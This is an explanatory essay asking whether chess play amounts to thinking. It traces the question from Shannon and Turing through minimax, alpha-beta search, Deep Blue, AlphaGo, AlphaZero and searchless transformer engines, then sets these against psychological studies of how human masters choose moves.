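# Does playing chess count as thinking? What superhuman game play shows about machine minds

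## What is being asked when we ask whether chess is thinking?

Chess is a board game in which two players each try to trap the other's king, which is called checkmate. Both players see the whole board and there are no dice, so skill decides most games. People have long taken skill at chess as a mark of intellect. On 11 May 1997, the IBM machine Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and computers now play better than any human. A program or machine that only plays a board game, as Deep Blue did, is called an *engine*. People were already arguing about whether such machines could think before any engines existed.

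The question of whether chess is thinking owes its usual form to Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. His paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) outlined a program that could play a fair game on the computers then under construction. One reason he gave for choosing chess was that people generally consider skilful play to require "thinking". If a machine could play skilfully, he argued, we would have to either admit that mechanized thinking is possible or "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

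In the early 1910s, the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built an automaton that played a king and rook against a lone king and forced checkmate. The IEEE Computer Society's *Leonardo Torres y Quevedo* quotes a 1915 magazine account, according to which he claimed that "the limits within which thought is really necessary need to be better defined", not that his machine thought.

### Two claims in one sentence

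"Skilful chess requires thinking" can mean that a person has to think to play well, or that anything that plays well is thinking. Shannon's dilemma depends on the second claim. The first doesn't show that a machine thinks unless we add that thinking is the only way to find good moves, which could be false even if people do have to think.

Skilled play doesn't always require thinking, as the game of Nim in Shannon's paper shows. Players take turns removing one or more matches from any one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A newcomer has to think hard about it, but there is a formula for winning. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. With piles of 3, 5 and 7, the rows are 011, 101 and 111, and the right-hand column has three ones. Taking one match from the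 pile of 7 changes its row to 110, which leaves two ones in every column and puts the opponent in a losing position. The Nimotron, a machine Westinghouse exhibited at the New York World's Fair, played Nim perfectly, and nobody needs to credit it with thought.

So we can escape the dilemma in a way Shannon did not list, by keeping the concept of thinking unchanged, agreeing that Kasparov thinks when he plays chess, and giving up only the belief that good moves are a sure sign of thought.

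That way out is harder to defend for chess than for Nim. Nobody knows a formula that sorts chess positions into won, drawn and lost, and Shannon doubted that anyone would find a simple one. A chess program has to rely on approximations, and he expected its procedure to involve general principles, trial and error, and "something of the nature of judgement". A defender of the claim about every kind of player can therefore reply that Nim is a special case, and that where there is no short cut, playing well means weighing alternatives, which is what we call thinking. This is a serious argument, and whether it works depends on what the program's weighing consists of and on how much the word "thinking" covers.

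The other option, restricting the concept of thinking, has a danger that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952. The philosopher Jack Copeland printed the discussion in *The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection of Turing's writings. Turing said that as soon as people can see cause and effect working themselves out, they stop calling the process thinking and regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". This could lead us to define thinking as whatever mental processes we do not understand. On that definition, no machine that its makers understood could ever think, and each advance in brain science would reduce how much human mental activity counted as thinking. Turing's colleague Max Newman made the point with the mosaics of Ravenna, which are still pictures even though binoculars show only coloured stones and cement.

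People can still narrow the concept of thinking, but they need a reason other than the fact that a machine has just succeeded.

### Why chess became the test

Shannon's remaining reasons were practical. The rules of chess are exact, the goal is definite, and a board of separate squares and pieces translates easily into numbers. The game is also "neither so simple as to be trivial nor too difficult for satisfactory solution". A program that plays random legal moves is easy to write but plays badly. Shannon played a few games against that strategy and generally gave checkmate in four or five moves. Perfect play is out of reach because there are too many possible games to examine. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side produces roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves about 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined one line of play every microsecond would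 need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

Chess skill ranges widely, from random play to perfect play. Edgar Allan Poe overlooked this when he wrote about Wolfgang von Kempelen's eighteenth-century "automaton". He argued that a true machine would always win, so a person must be operating this one, which sometimes lost. A chess master was hidden inside, but as Shannon observed, Poe's conclusion does not follow from his argument.

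Skill at chess can also be measured. Shannon, in *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), a popular version of the same work, noted that games against human opponents would give a clear measure of the machine's ability. Chess federations now express playing strength as an *Elo rating*, a number that is meaningful only in comparison with other ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, that player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 200 points higher is expected to score about 76 per cent, and one rated 400 points higher about 91 per cent. The calculation uses only game results, so two players who choose their moves in entirely different ways can have the same rating.

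Donald Michie, a wartime colleague of Turing's who later founded a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh, counted the rating scale among the advantages of chess for research. In the passage that Copeland quotes, Michie also said that chess calls on the full range of cognitive functions, from calculation and rote learning to analogy and imagination. That is plausible for people, but it was a guess about machines, and a program that reached the top level of play by calculation alone would refute it.

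Researchers nonetheless came to call chess the "drosophila" of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly widely used in genetics research. According to Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, they seem to have meant that chess is familiar and relatively simple to experiment on, yet can still yield knowledge about more complex systems. The comparison assumes that lessons from chess apply to minds in general. The Computer History Museum traces this assumption to a philosophical tradition, inherited by the field's founders, that ranked logic and problem-solving above bodily, emotional and social forms of intelligence. If that is right, choosing chess as the test already assumed part of the answer about what counts as thinking.

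### Five things "thinking" can mean

In its loosest sense, thinking is solving problems by any means. Shannon's popular article gives a position in which White sacrifices a rook, then the queen, and mates with a knight on the third move. Amateurs often overlook such combinations, but he expected a machine to find this one quickly. If finding it is thinking, we need only watch a machine play to see how often it finds the right move and in what kinds of position. Newman took this view in the 1952 broadcast. As he read Turing's proposed test for machines, one is "not allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the method". Engines clearly think in this sense, but so, to a small extent, does the Nimotron, and most people who ask whether machines think mean something more.

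People who ask whether chess is thinking often have in mind deliberate, step-by-step reasoning: if I take the pawn, the queen takes back and my rook is then undefended, so I had better not. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to reason aloud in this way, and Shannon reports one case in which a master went through 16 lines of play and 44 positions. The question is then whether the machine goes through intermediate steps, and whether it would have chosen another move if one of them had come out differently. We can't learn this from the record of moves, so we have to look inside the machine. Even if its steps were unlike those of de Groot's master, that would not show that it isn't thinking. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing raised the possibility that machines do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people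 do. He called this a very strong objection to any test based on imitating a person.

Thinking can also mean *understanding what one is doing*. Two beginners might play the same eight opening moves, one from memory and the other knowing what each move is for. We could tell them apart when the opponent plays something odd, or when a teacher asks why the bishop went there. Turing pointed out that examiners use an oral examination to discover whether a candidate understands the subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". For a machine, we would want to know whether it can cope with cases that nobody prepared it for, and whether its moves rest on anything that deserves to be called a reason. Playing from memory does not by itself count against a player. Shannon proposed storing a few hundred standard openings in the machine and thought this hardly cheating, since masters play their openings from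 memory too.

*Conscious thought* raises another question. A human player feels a lurch on seeing that the queen is lost, but does losing feel like anything to an engine? No record of moves is direct evidence either way. Geoffrey Jefferson, the neurosurgeon on the BBC panel, complained that machines "show no delight at having done something never done before". The philosopher Richard Braithwaite replied that the panel had only to decide whether machines could do what is properly called thinking, not whether they could feel. But he also suspected that a machine would need something like appetites before it could learn from experience in general, because appetites determine what a creature attends to. If so, thinking and feeling may be harder to separate than he implied.

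Finally, the word can refer to *a general capacity to reason*. A person who can work out a rook ending can also work out a railway connection or learn a card game. Jefferson described this as shifting knowledge gained about one thing to another set of problems. A *narrow* system does one kind of task, while a *general* one handles many kinds, including some nobody prepared it for. A chess engine is narrow by definition, so in this sense its good play is at most a small part of thinking, and we need to ask what else the same machine can do. Newman thought solving chess problems was a long way from inventing new mathematical concepts. He suggested that the doubtful cases begin with something more modest, a machine that could solve mathematical problems with no known method by getting ideas that were better than random.

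A machine can count as thinking under some of these meanings but not others. Much of the disagreement over chess is between people using different meanings.

### Turing's six questions

Turing wrote in 1950 that the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. On that forecast, people would accept the first horn of Shannon's dilemma, that mechanized thinking is possible, because usage had changed, and no one would have to prove it.

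Alan Turing's essay on computer chess, which survives as a typescript titled *Digital computers applied to games* (1953), opens with four possible meanings of the question "Could one make a machine to play chess?" It then adds two questions that he thought readers would want to ask.

| Could one make a machine that would… | Turing's short answer |
|---|---|
| 1. obey the rules, for instance by playing random legal moves? | Certainly. |
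| 2. solve chess problems, such as whether White can force mate in three? | Certainly; if nobody had done it yet, they had something better to do. |
| 3. play a reasonably good game, taking two or three minutes over a move? | Yes, but a higher standard needs a more complex machine. |
| 4. improve its play, game by game, from experience? | He believed so. |
| 5. answer questions so that nobody could tell its answers from a person's? | He believed so, and knew of no really convincing argument either way. |
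| 6. have feelings like yours and mine? | "I shall never know", any more than he could be certain about another person's. |

Later machines can be ranked by how far they get on the list. In November 1951 a program by Dietrich Prinz, who worked for the engineering firm Ferranti, had already achieved part of the second item. It solved mate-in-two problems by trying every possible move, several thousand on average, and took longer than a person would. It could not play a whole game. Shannon's imagined machine reaches the third item but goes no further, since by his own account its chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. Turing devoted most of the essay to this third item and gave a set of rules for choosing moves. His wording only requires the machine to cope with an ordinary position, one that is "not particularly unusual".

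For the fourth rung, Turing suggested letting the machine try different values for the pieces and keep whichever gave the best results. He was willing to call that learning, "though it is not quite representative of learning as we know it". The fifth rung extends beyond chess to any subject a questioner raises. In the 1952 broadcast, he guessed that a machine would need at least another hundred years to stand a chance with no questions barred.

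Turing held that in the first five questions, one may replace "make a machine" with "programme an electronic computer" without changing the question, but he was not sure that this holds for the sixth, which is about feelings. Copeland takes him to have treated thinking and feeling as independent, so that one could accept that a machine could think while having no answer about whether one could feel.

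None of these questions is specifically about deliberate reasoning. The first five are about what a machine can do, and we could answer yes to any of them without knowing how the machine chose any of its moves.

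## How does a machine choose a move?

Most chess engines *search* through possible moves and replies, and where they stop searching they apply an *evaluation function*, a rule or network that scores how good the position is for one side. Shannon and Turing both described machines of this kind before any computer could play a full game, and the strongest engines of 2026 still work this way. But the balance between search and evaluation has shifted a long way. In 2024 researchers built a program that plays at the level of a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, with almost no search during the game.

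### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Suppose you have two possible moves, A and B, and your opponent has two replies to each. After A, the replies lead to positions with evaluations of 3 and 5, where higher numbers are better for you. After B, they lead to 2 and 9. A competent opponent will choose the reply with the lower evaluation, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. A is therefore the better move, even though one of the replies to B would lead to the highest evaluation.

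A program using *minimax* chooses the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best replies. To look further ahead, it works backwards from the positions where its search stops. It takes the lowest score wherever the opponent is to move and the highest wherever it is to move itself, until it reaches the current position.

Minimax can fairly be called step-by-step reasoning, because its intermediate results affect which move the machine chooses. If the first reply to B had led to a 4, B would have been worth 4 and the machine would have played it. But minimax works on any numbers, so any chess knowledge the machine has must be in its rules for generating moves and its evaluation function.

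In the example, the program can find the right move without looking at the 9. Once it has worked out that A is worth 3 and found that one reply to B leads to 2, it can stop. The opponent can always choose that reply, so B is worth at most 2, and A is better whatever the rest of B contains. Programmers call this *alpha-beta pruning*, after two bounds that the program keeps during the search. Alpha is the score it can already guarantee, and beta is the most that the opponent needs to concede. Pruning saves work without lowering the quality of the move. How much it saves depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had come to the 9 first, it would have had to look at the 2 as well.

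Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, dates the idea to 1958 at the latest and reports how much it can save. A chess position offers about 35 moves on average. A search four moves deep, two by each side, therefore ends in 35⁴ = 1,500,625 positions. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that for *W* moves per position and a depth of *D*, the smallest number of end positions that alpha-beta must examine is

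*W*^⌈*D*/2⌉ + *W*^⌊*D*/2⌋ − 1,

where the first pair of brackets rounds up and the second rounds down. For 35 moves and a depth of four, that is 35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449, about one six-hundredth of the full number. At a depth of eight it is 3,001,249, so perfect pruning lets a machine look twice as far ahead for only about double the work of the unpruned search at depth four.

Pruning works best when the program examines the best move first at every position, but a program that could always do that wouldn't need to search. Real engines use rules of thumb to guess which moves are good, such as trying captures early, or a move that has just refuted a similar line. These guesses speed up even this mechanical part of the search.

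The search also has to stop somewhere, and stopping at the wrong moment can give a misleading evaluation. Shannon pointed out that if White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, counting the pieces at that moment puts White a queen ahead. Engines therefore follow captures until the position is quiet, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Marsland describes a position in which Black's queen is doomed, but Black can block the attacking bishop with four pawns in turn. Each sacrifice delays the loss of the queen, until it falls beyond the depth of the search. The program then evaluates the position as if Black had lost four pawns but saved the queen. Programmers call this the *horizon effect*.

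### Turing's paper machine

Shannon published an evaluation function in 1950, only as an illustration. It gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, deducted half a point for each badly placed pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available. Turing and the economist David Champernowne had devised their own rules in 1948. Turing's 1953 essay includes a set of rules and a full game he played with them, working out the machine's moves on paper. Its evaluation function is the earliest that we can follow through a real game.

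Turing gave a pawn 1 point, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10, with 1,000 for checkmate. He then divided White's total by Black's, which encourages the side that is ahead to exchange pieces. If White has 20 points and Black has 15, the ratio is 1.33. If they exchange queens, the totals fall to 10 and 5 and the ratio rises to 2, although White is still 5 points ahead.

His rules for searching were selective. The machine considers each of its own possible moves and every reply. After that it follows only "considerable" moves, which are recaptures, captures of an undefended piece, captures of a more valuable piece by a less valuable one, and checkmates. When none of these is left, the position is "dead" and the machine counts the pieces. Neither side has to keep capturing, so the machine also compares each capture with the value of leaving the position as it is.

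Many moves score equally on this count, especially in the opening. To choose between them, Turing added a "position-play value", which is calculated without looking ahead. For most pieces it includes the square root of the number of moves available, with a capture counting as two moves. A rook, bishop or knight earns 1 point for having a defender and another half point for a second one. Castling and advancing pawns also earn credit. To penalize an exposed king, the machine counts the moves a queen would have from the king's square and subtracts the square root of that number.

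The machine lost to Alick Glennie, a colleague of Turing's, in Manchester in 1952. Turing used the rules to work out its moves as White. In the version of the game that later books reprint, White resigned after 29 moves, having taken a pawn with its queen and let a rook pin the queen against the king. Turing's typescript gives different moves from move 21 onwards and ends in checkmate. In the typescript, he wrote "Heads in the sand!" beside two rook moves that only put off trouble, a problem later named the horizon effect. He called the whole system "a caricature of my own play" because he had based it on introspection, and he remarked that its oversights resembled his own.

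The recorded game does not always follow Turing's rules. Friedel and Kasparov (2017), in *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*, report that when the software company ChessBase turned the rules into a working engine in 2004, its moves differed from Turing's in ten places, including the very first. Turing had advanced the king's pawn two squares, but his rules favor one square, because the longer step gains 0.2 points more for the pawn and loses 0.4 points more for exposing the king. The programmers suspected a mistake of their own and asked Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, to write a second version. Its moves differed from Turing's in most of the same places. Donald Michie, who had known Turing, told the programmers to look for the bug in Turing, who cared about the general principle and not about details.

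Turing evidently knew that the short pawn move was pointless and didn't bother to calculate it. Friedel and Kasparov compare this to alpha-beta pruning, but the comparison is too generous, because alpha-beta skips a move only when the scores already calculated show that it cannot matter, and Turing skipped one that his rules preferred. The fatal queen move also seems to have been a slip, since the ChessBase engine would have moved a rook instead. A person who spends a quarter of an hour or more per move carrying out a program by hand is apt to start using their own judgment, and some of the moves in this game are Turing's and not the machine's. A modern computer runs the rules without such lapses in under five milliseconds a move.

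### Deep Blue

Turing expected speed to help less than people thought. He guessed that a computer would need about a second just to count the 30 legal moves in a position. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and, according to Copeland, could look as many as fourteen turns ahead.

Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described the machine in *Deep Blue* (2002). The speed came from several hundred chips they built only for chess. An ordinary parallel computer searched the first few moves of each line and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few moves and evaluated the positions at the end. The machine used alpha-beta search and searched forcing lines, such as checks and captures, more deeply.

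Deep Blue's evaluation function was also built into the hardware. It recognised around 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on an open file or a weakness in front of the king, and gave each a value. People chose the patterns and did most of the tuning by hand. Deep Blue is rightly the standard example of *brute force*, meaning search that relies on examining very many positions rather than selecting a few. It also relied on human knowledge of chess to evaluate the positions where its searches ended.

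### AlphaGo

That method failed for Go, in which players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A position has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. The larger difficulty was that nobody could write a good evaluation function, because Go has no simple measure like counting a chess queen as nine pawns. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind that replaced the hand-written rule with neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers set by training on examples. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none.

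AlphaGo uses two main networks. A *policy network* gives each legal move a probability from the position alone, and a *value network* estimates who will win. DeepMind trained them in stages:

1. The team trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games by strong human players, until it predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time in positions it had not met in training.
2. They made a copy and had it play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less so. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.
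3. The improved copy then played itself many more times, and the team trained the value network to predict the winner from positions in those games.

In the last stage, the team first trained a value network on complete human games, but it memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network could predict the result by recognising the game. The team fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play. The errors were then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

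During play, AlphaGo doesn't try every move to a fixed depth. It runs a large number of simulations, each of which follows a single line into the tree of possible moves. At each position *s* along the way, it picks the move *a* with the highest total of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*), where *u*(*s*, *a*) ∝ *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

Here *Q* is the average evaluation from all earlier simulations that included the move, *P* is the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search, and *N* is the number of simulations that have included it. The term *u* is a bonus for moves with a high *P* and a low *N*, and it shrinks with every visit. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the missing factor is the same for every move in the position.

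If that factor is 1, a move with *Q* = 0.50, *P* = 0.6 and five visits has a bonus of 0.6/6 = 0.10 and a total of 0.60. A second move with *Q* = 0.48, *P* = 0.3 and one visit has a bonus of 0.3/2 = 0.15 and a total of 0.63. The next simulation tries the second move, although it has done slightly worse so far. That visit lowers its bonus to 0.10, and if its average hasn't improved, the search goes back to the first move.

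When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree built so far, the policy network supplies probabilities for the moves from there. AlphaGo then takes the value network's estimate of the position, *v*, and plays the game out to the end with a fast, crude policy to get a result, *z*. It combines the two as (1 − λ)*v* + λ*z*, and an even mixture, λ = 0.5, worked best. AlphaGo then updates *Q* and *N* for every move on the line. When its time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

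AlphaGo's policy network was first trained to imitate people, and a copy of it then improved through self-play. The copy was the stronger player, but AlphaGo did better when its search used the original. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the copy to settle on a single best one.

Even without search, the improved copy of the policy network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the best open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

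### AlphaZero

AlphaGo still started from human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of the game and a network full of random numbers. AlphaZero also dropped the crude play-outs, so all evaluations came from the network, which now produced both the move probabilities and the value estimate.

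Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, learns in the same way, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes what the training rewards. The engine plays against itself and uses search to choose every move. Suppose the search makes 400 visits in some position, with 300 going to one move, 80 to another and 20 to a third. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities for these moves come closer to 75, 20 and 5 per cent. It also adjusts the value estimate towards the final result of the game. Searching with a network usually finds better moves than the network does on its own, so the search results give the network a better target to learn from. The improved network then makes the next round of searches better. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in this way.

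AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading alpha-beta engine whose evaluation function was still hand-written. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second. Stockfish examined about 70 million, nearly 900 times as many, and Deep Blue had examined 2,500 times as many as AlphaZero.

AlphaZero examined fewer positions but used far more computation on each, so these numbers don't show that it replaced calculation with judgement. Silver and colleagues note that running such networks takes several orders of magnitude more computation than a traditional evaluation function. A version of AlphaGo that ran on several machines used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. AlphaZero shows that a program can benefit from using its computation to judge positions well and to choose which positions to judge. This brings it closer to a chess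 master who examines a few dozen positions, though AlphaZero still examined 80,000 a second.

### Playing without search

If an engine with better judgement can search less, one with good enough judgement might not need to search at all. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 270 million adjustable numbers, only on chess positions.

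The training data came from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. For each of the 530 million positions in them, Stockfish 16 spent a twentieth of a second on every legal move and estimated the chance of winning after it. That produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. The network learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the program uses the network to make one prediction for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without working out what the opponent might reply.

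On Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895 against people at blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. The median grandmaster there has a blitz rating of 2730, according to *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). The program also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it could not have achieved that score by remembering answers.

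The result needs qualifying because the program had some help from Stockfish in finishing games. When it was winning easily, many moves had a predicted chance of winning close to 100 per cent, and nothing in the program made it stick to one plan. In one game, a smaller version could have given checkmate in three moves but instead began a checkmate in five, with no guarantee that it would continue with it on the next turn. Drifting like this could lead to a draw or even a loss. So whenever the program's top five moves all had predictions above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, Stockfish chose among them. The network's rating would presumably be lower without this help, although the help came only in games that were already won.

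The other is that its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer several explanations: people resign lost games and bots don't, the two groups may be rated on different scales, and bots punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. We would expect such mistakes from a player that never checks the opponent's reply. The Stockfish setting that supplied the training data rated 2713 against bots, so we would expect the network to score less than 10 per cent of the points in a match against it.

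The researchers also ran a tournament in which AlphaZero and Leela played with and without search. The tournament's ratings can be compared only with one another.

| Engine | Policy network only | Value network only | Both, with 400 simulations a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds several hundred Elo points to both engines' ratings. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero with search would score about 98 per cent against its own policy network, and Leela with search would score about 96 per cent against its own. But Leela's policy network without search is rated only 178 points below AlphaZero with search, so better training had made up for most of the points that search added to AlphaZero.

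Leela's networks have improved since. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one called BT4, which plays at grandmaster level from its policy network alone and won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. Bhaskar and colleagues describe its successor, BT5, with 240 million adjustable numbers, as near-superhuman without search. Networks like these may still carry out something like a search between receiving the position and producing the probabilities. Their moves can't show whether they do, so researchers have had to look inside the networks to find out.

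### How strong engines are in 2026

The best engines use both a trained network and a search. Stockfish now uses a small, very fast network in place of its hand-written evaluation function, and it still uses alpha-beta search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that, as of 19 April 2026, the Computer Chess Rating Lists, a long-running series of matches between engines, had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. That gap predicts a score of about 77 per cent for Stockfish against Leela.

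The highest rating that any person has reached in ordinary tournament chess is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. Stockfish is rated 770 points higher. Nobody doubts that it is stronger than any person, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain, because the two ratings come from separate pools of players, and the engines on the list earn theirs by playing each other. If the ratings were directly comparable, Stockfish would score about 99 per cent against Carlsen at his peak.

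Stockfish's lead over Leela is also evidence against the simple view that learned judgement is gradually replacing calculation. Alpha-beta search, whose core method is older than the microchip, is still at the top of the list. The evaluation function applied at the end of each line has changed.

### Where the skill comes from

These machines differ in where their knowledge of the game comes from, how much they search before a move, and what they learn.

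| Machine | Source of its knowledge | Search before each move | What training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's rules | Turing's view of his own play | Every move and reply, then captures and mates | Nothing |
| Deep Blue | Its designers' knowledge of chess | About 200 million positions a second | Very little; people did most of the tuning |
| AlphaGo | Human games, then self-play | Simulations that its networks guide | Move probabilities and evaluation |
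| AlphaZero | The rules and self-play | About 80,000 positions a second | Move probabilities and evaluation |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | Stockfish's estimates for positions from human games | None, apart from help in won games | The predicted chance of winning after each move |
| Stockfish 16 | Estimates from an earlier Stockfish with hand-written rules | Alpha-beta search | Evaluation |

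The transformer doesn't search when it plays, but every number it learned from was the result of a search, and those searches would have taken one copy of Stockfish 24 years. The word "amortized" in the paper's title means that the calculation is done in advance and its benefit is spread over all the network's later games. AlphaZero's policy network likewise learned from the visit counts of earlier searches. Anyone who thinks that calculating is what makes chess a form of thinking therefore has to decide whether calculation done before the game counts.

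## Do people think when they play chess?

A master who finds a good move in two seconds has had little time to calculate, so the move must depend mostly on what the master learned before the game. Neural networks that play without search also rely on earlier learning. Psychologists disagree about how much of a master's strength comes from recognising familiar patterns and how much from looking ahead.

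### De Groot's think-aloud experiments

Between 1938 and 1943, Adriaan de Groot showed players unfamiliar positions from real games and asked them to choose a move as they would in a tournament, while saying aloud everything that went through their minds. His subjects included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. The masters chose better moves but did not calculate further ahead. De Groot (1978) recalls in *Thought and Choice in Chess* that he had expected them to do both.

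He compared five grandmasters with five experts (strong players below master level) on one position. A half-move is a move by one side.

| Average per player | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9.6 minutes | 12.8 minutes |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| All moves mentioned | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Longest line calculated | 6.8 half-moves | 6.6 half-moves |

These differences were small, but the quality of the moves differed greatly. Four of the grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won the game, while all five experts missed the win. De Groot concluded that the grandmasters knew almost at once where to look. Their calculations were more relevant, though not necessarily more extensive.

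Ten players and one position are a small sample, and the counts include only what the players said. Alekhine gave little more than a summary of his thoughts, and Paul Keres's report was even shorter. A grandmaster who checks a line in a second may not mention it, so the table could understate how much the grandmasters calculated.

The players' reports show that they reasoned step by step and that what they found along the way changed which move they played. They considered a move, found a problem, turned to another move and often came back to the first to examine it more deeply. De Groot called this "progressive deepening".

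But the reports also contain many preferences that the players could not explain. One expert remarked, "I feel like playing such a move in such a position." De Groot called a preference intuitive if it was too good to be explained by luck or taste, but the player could not trace it to a rule or a remembered game and could not fully justify it from the position. He thought intuition came from learning, including learning that the player was never aware of.

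### What a master sees in five seconds

If masters recognise what matters in a position, they should be better than weaker players from the first few seconds. De Groot tested this in 1944 by showing four players a series of positions, most for two to ten seconds, and asking them to reconstruct each from memory. Over 14 positions, Euwe and de Groot himself each scored 93 per cent of the possible points. A former champion of the city of Utrecht scored 68 per cent and a weaker club player 51 per cent.

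The players' comments suggest that the two masters remembered what the pieces were doing as well as where they stood. After a five-second look at a position with 22 pieces, Euwe placed them all correctly and had also noticed the only winning move. The Utrecht champion placed 17 correctly but thought the two sides had equal material, when Black was well ahead.

In another position, someone had mistakenly put a black pawn where a bishop belonged. De Groot, who did not know this, was sure Black had a bishop somewhere and tried to work out where. It couldn't be on one square because Black could castle, or on another because the queen could move there. He remembered what the pieces could do better than he remembered whether the bishop was on the board.

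Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, added a control for general memory. They tested a master, a good club player and a beginner on positions from real games and on positions with the pieces shuffled at random. After seeing a real middle-game position of 24 to 26 pieces for five seconds, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. On the random positions, all three did worse than the beginner did on the real ones, and the master had no advantage.

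Chase and Simon proposed that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, which they called *chunks*. If short-term memory holds about five items and each is a group of four or five pieces, a master can remember more than 20 pieces without having an unusual memory. Players tended to put down several pieces quickly and then pause, and Chase and Simon treated a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk.

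The master lost some of his advantage when positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and he complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of them. On nine new positions that were not mid-exchange, he placed 81 per cent of the pieces correctly, the club player 49 per cent and the beginner 33 per cent. The master recognised four of the nine from games he knew, but he did only slightly better on those (83 per cent) than on the rest (79 per cent), so his advantage did not come from remembering whole games.

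The result for random positions, which many textbooks repeat, was overstated. Herbert Simon himself later corrected it with the psychologist Fernand Gobet. They reviewed the experiments that had used random positions and found that strong players usually keep a small advantage. This fits the chunk theory, because a shuffled board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and a player who knows more patterns finds more of them.

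Recalling a position is different from choosing a move. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing judgement by briefly showing positions to 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, and asking which side was better. Skill accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in their errors. Strong players can evidently judge a position, as well as remember it, before they have time to calculate much.

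### Thinking as selective search

Simon already had a theory of thinking that could accommodate these findings. *Human Problem Solving* (1972), which he wrote with the computer scientist Allen Newell, describes thinking as a selective search through a *problem space*, which consists of the possible states of a problem and the operations that turn one state into another. A person solving the problem looks for a path to a state that meets the goal. In chess, the states are positions, the operations are legal moves and the goal is checkmate or, more often, an advantage. The space is far too large to search completely, so people use *heuristics*, rules of thumb for deciding what to examine.

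Chess is a model case for the theory because its states and operations are clear. De Groot's players also behaved much as the theory predicts, considering about 30 moves out of an enormous number. Recognition fits the theory too. The player recognizes a familiar pattern that suggests a move, imagines the resulting position, and uses the patterns there to decide what to try next.

This account doesn't require a brain, and Newell and Simon accepted that a machine that searched this way would be thinking. In the 1950s, they and the programmer Cliff Shaw built a chess program that proposed moves to serve particular goals, such as keeping the king safe or controlling the centre, and examined only a few positions. It played badly. Deep Blue was far stronger, but its brute-force search was far less like the way a person plays.

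Deep Blue was a poor model of how people play chess, but it did search a problem space, and it used heuristics to evaluate positions and to decide which lines to follow further. If thinking is selective search, as the theory holds, then Deep Blue was thinking, though it searched much less selectively than a grandmaster does.

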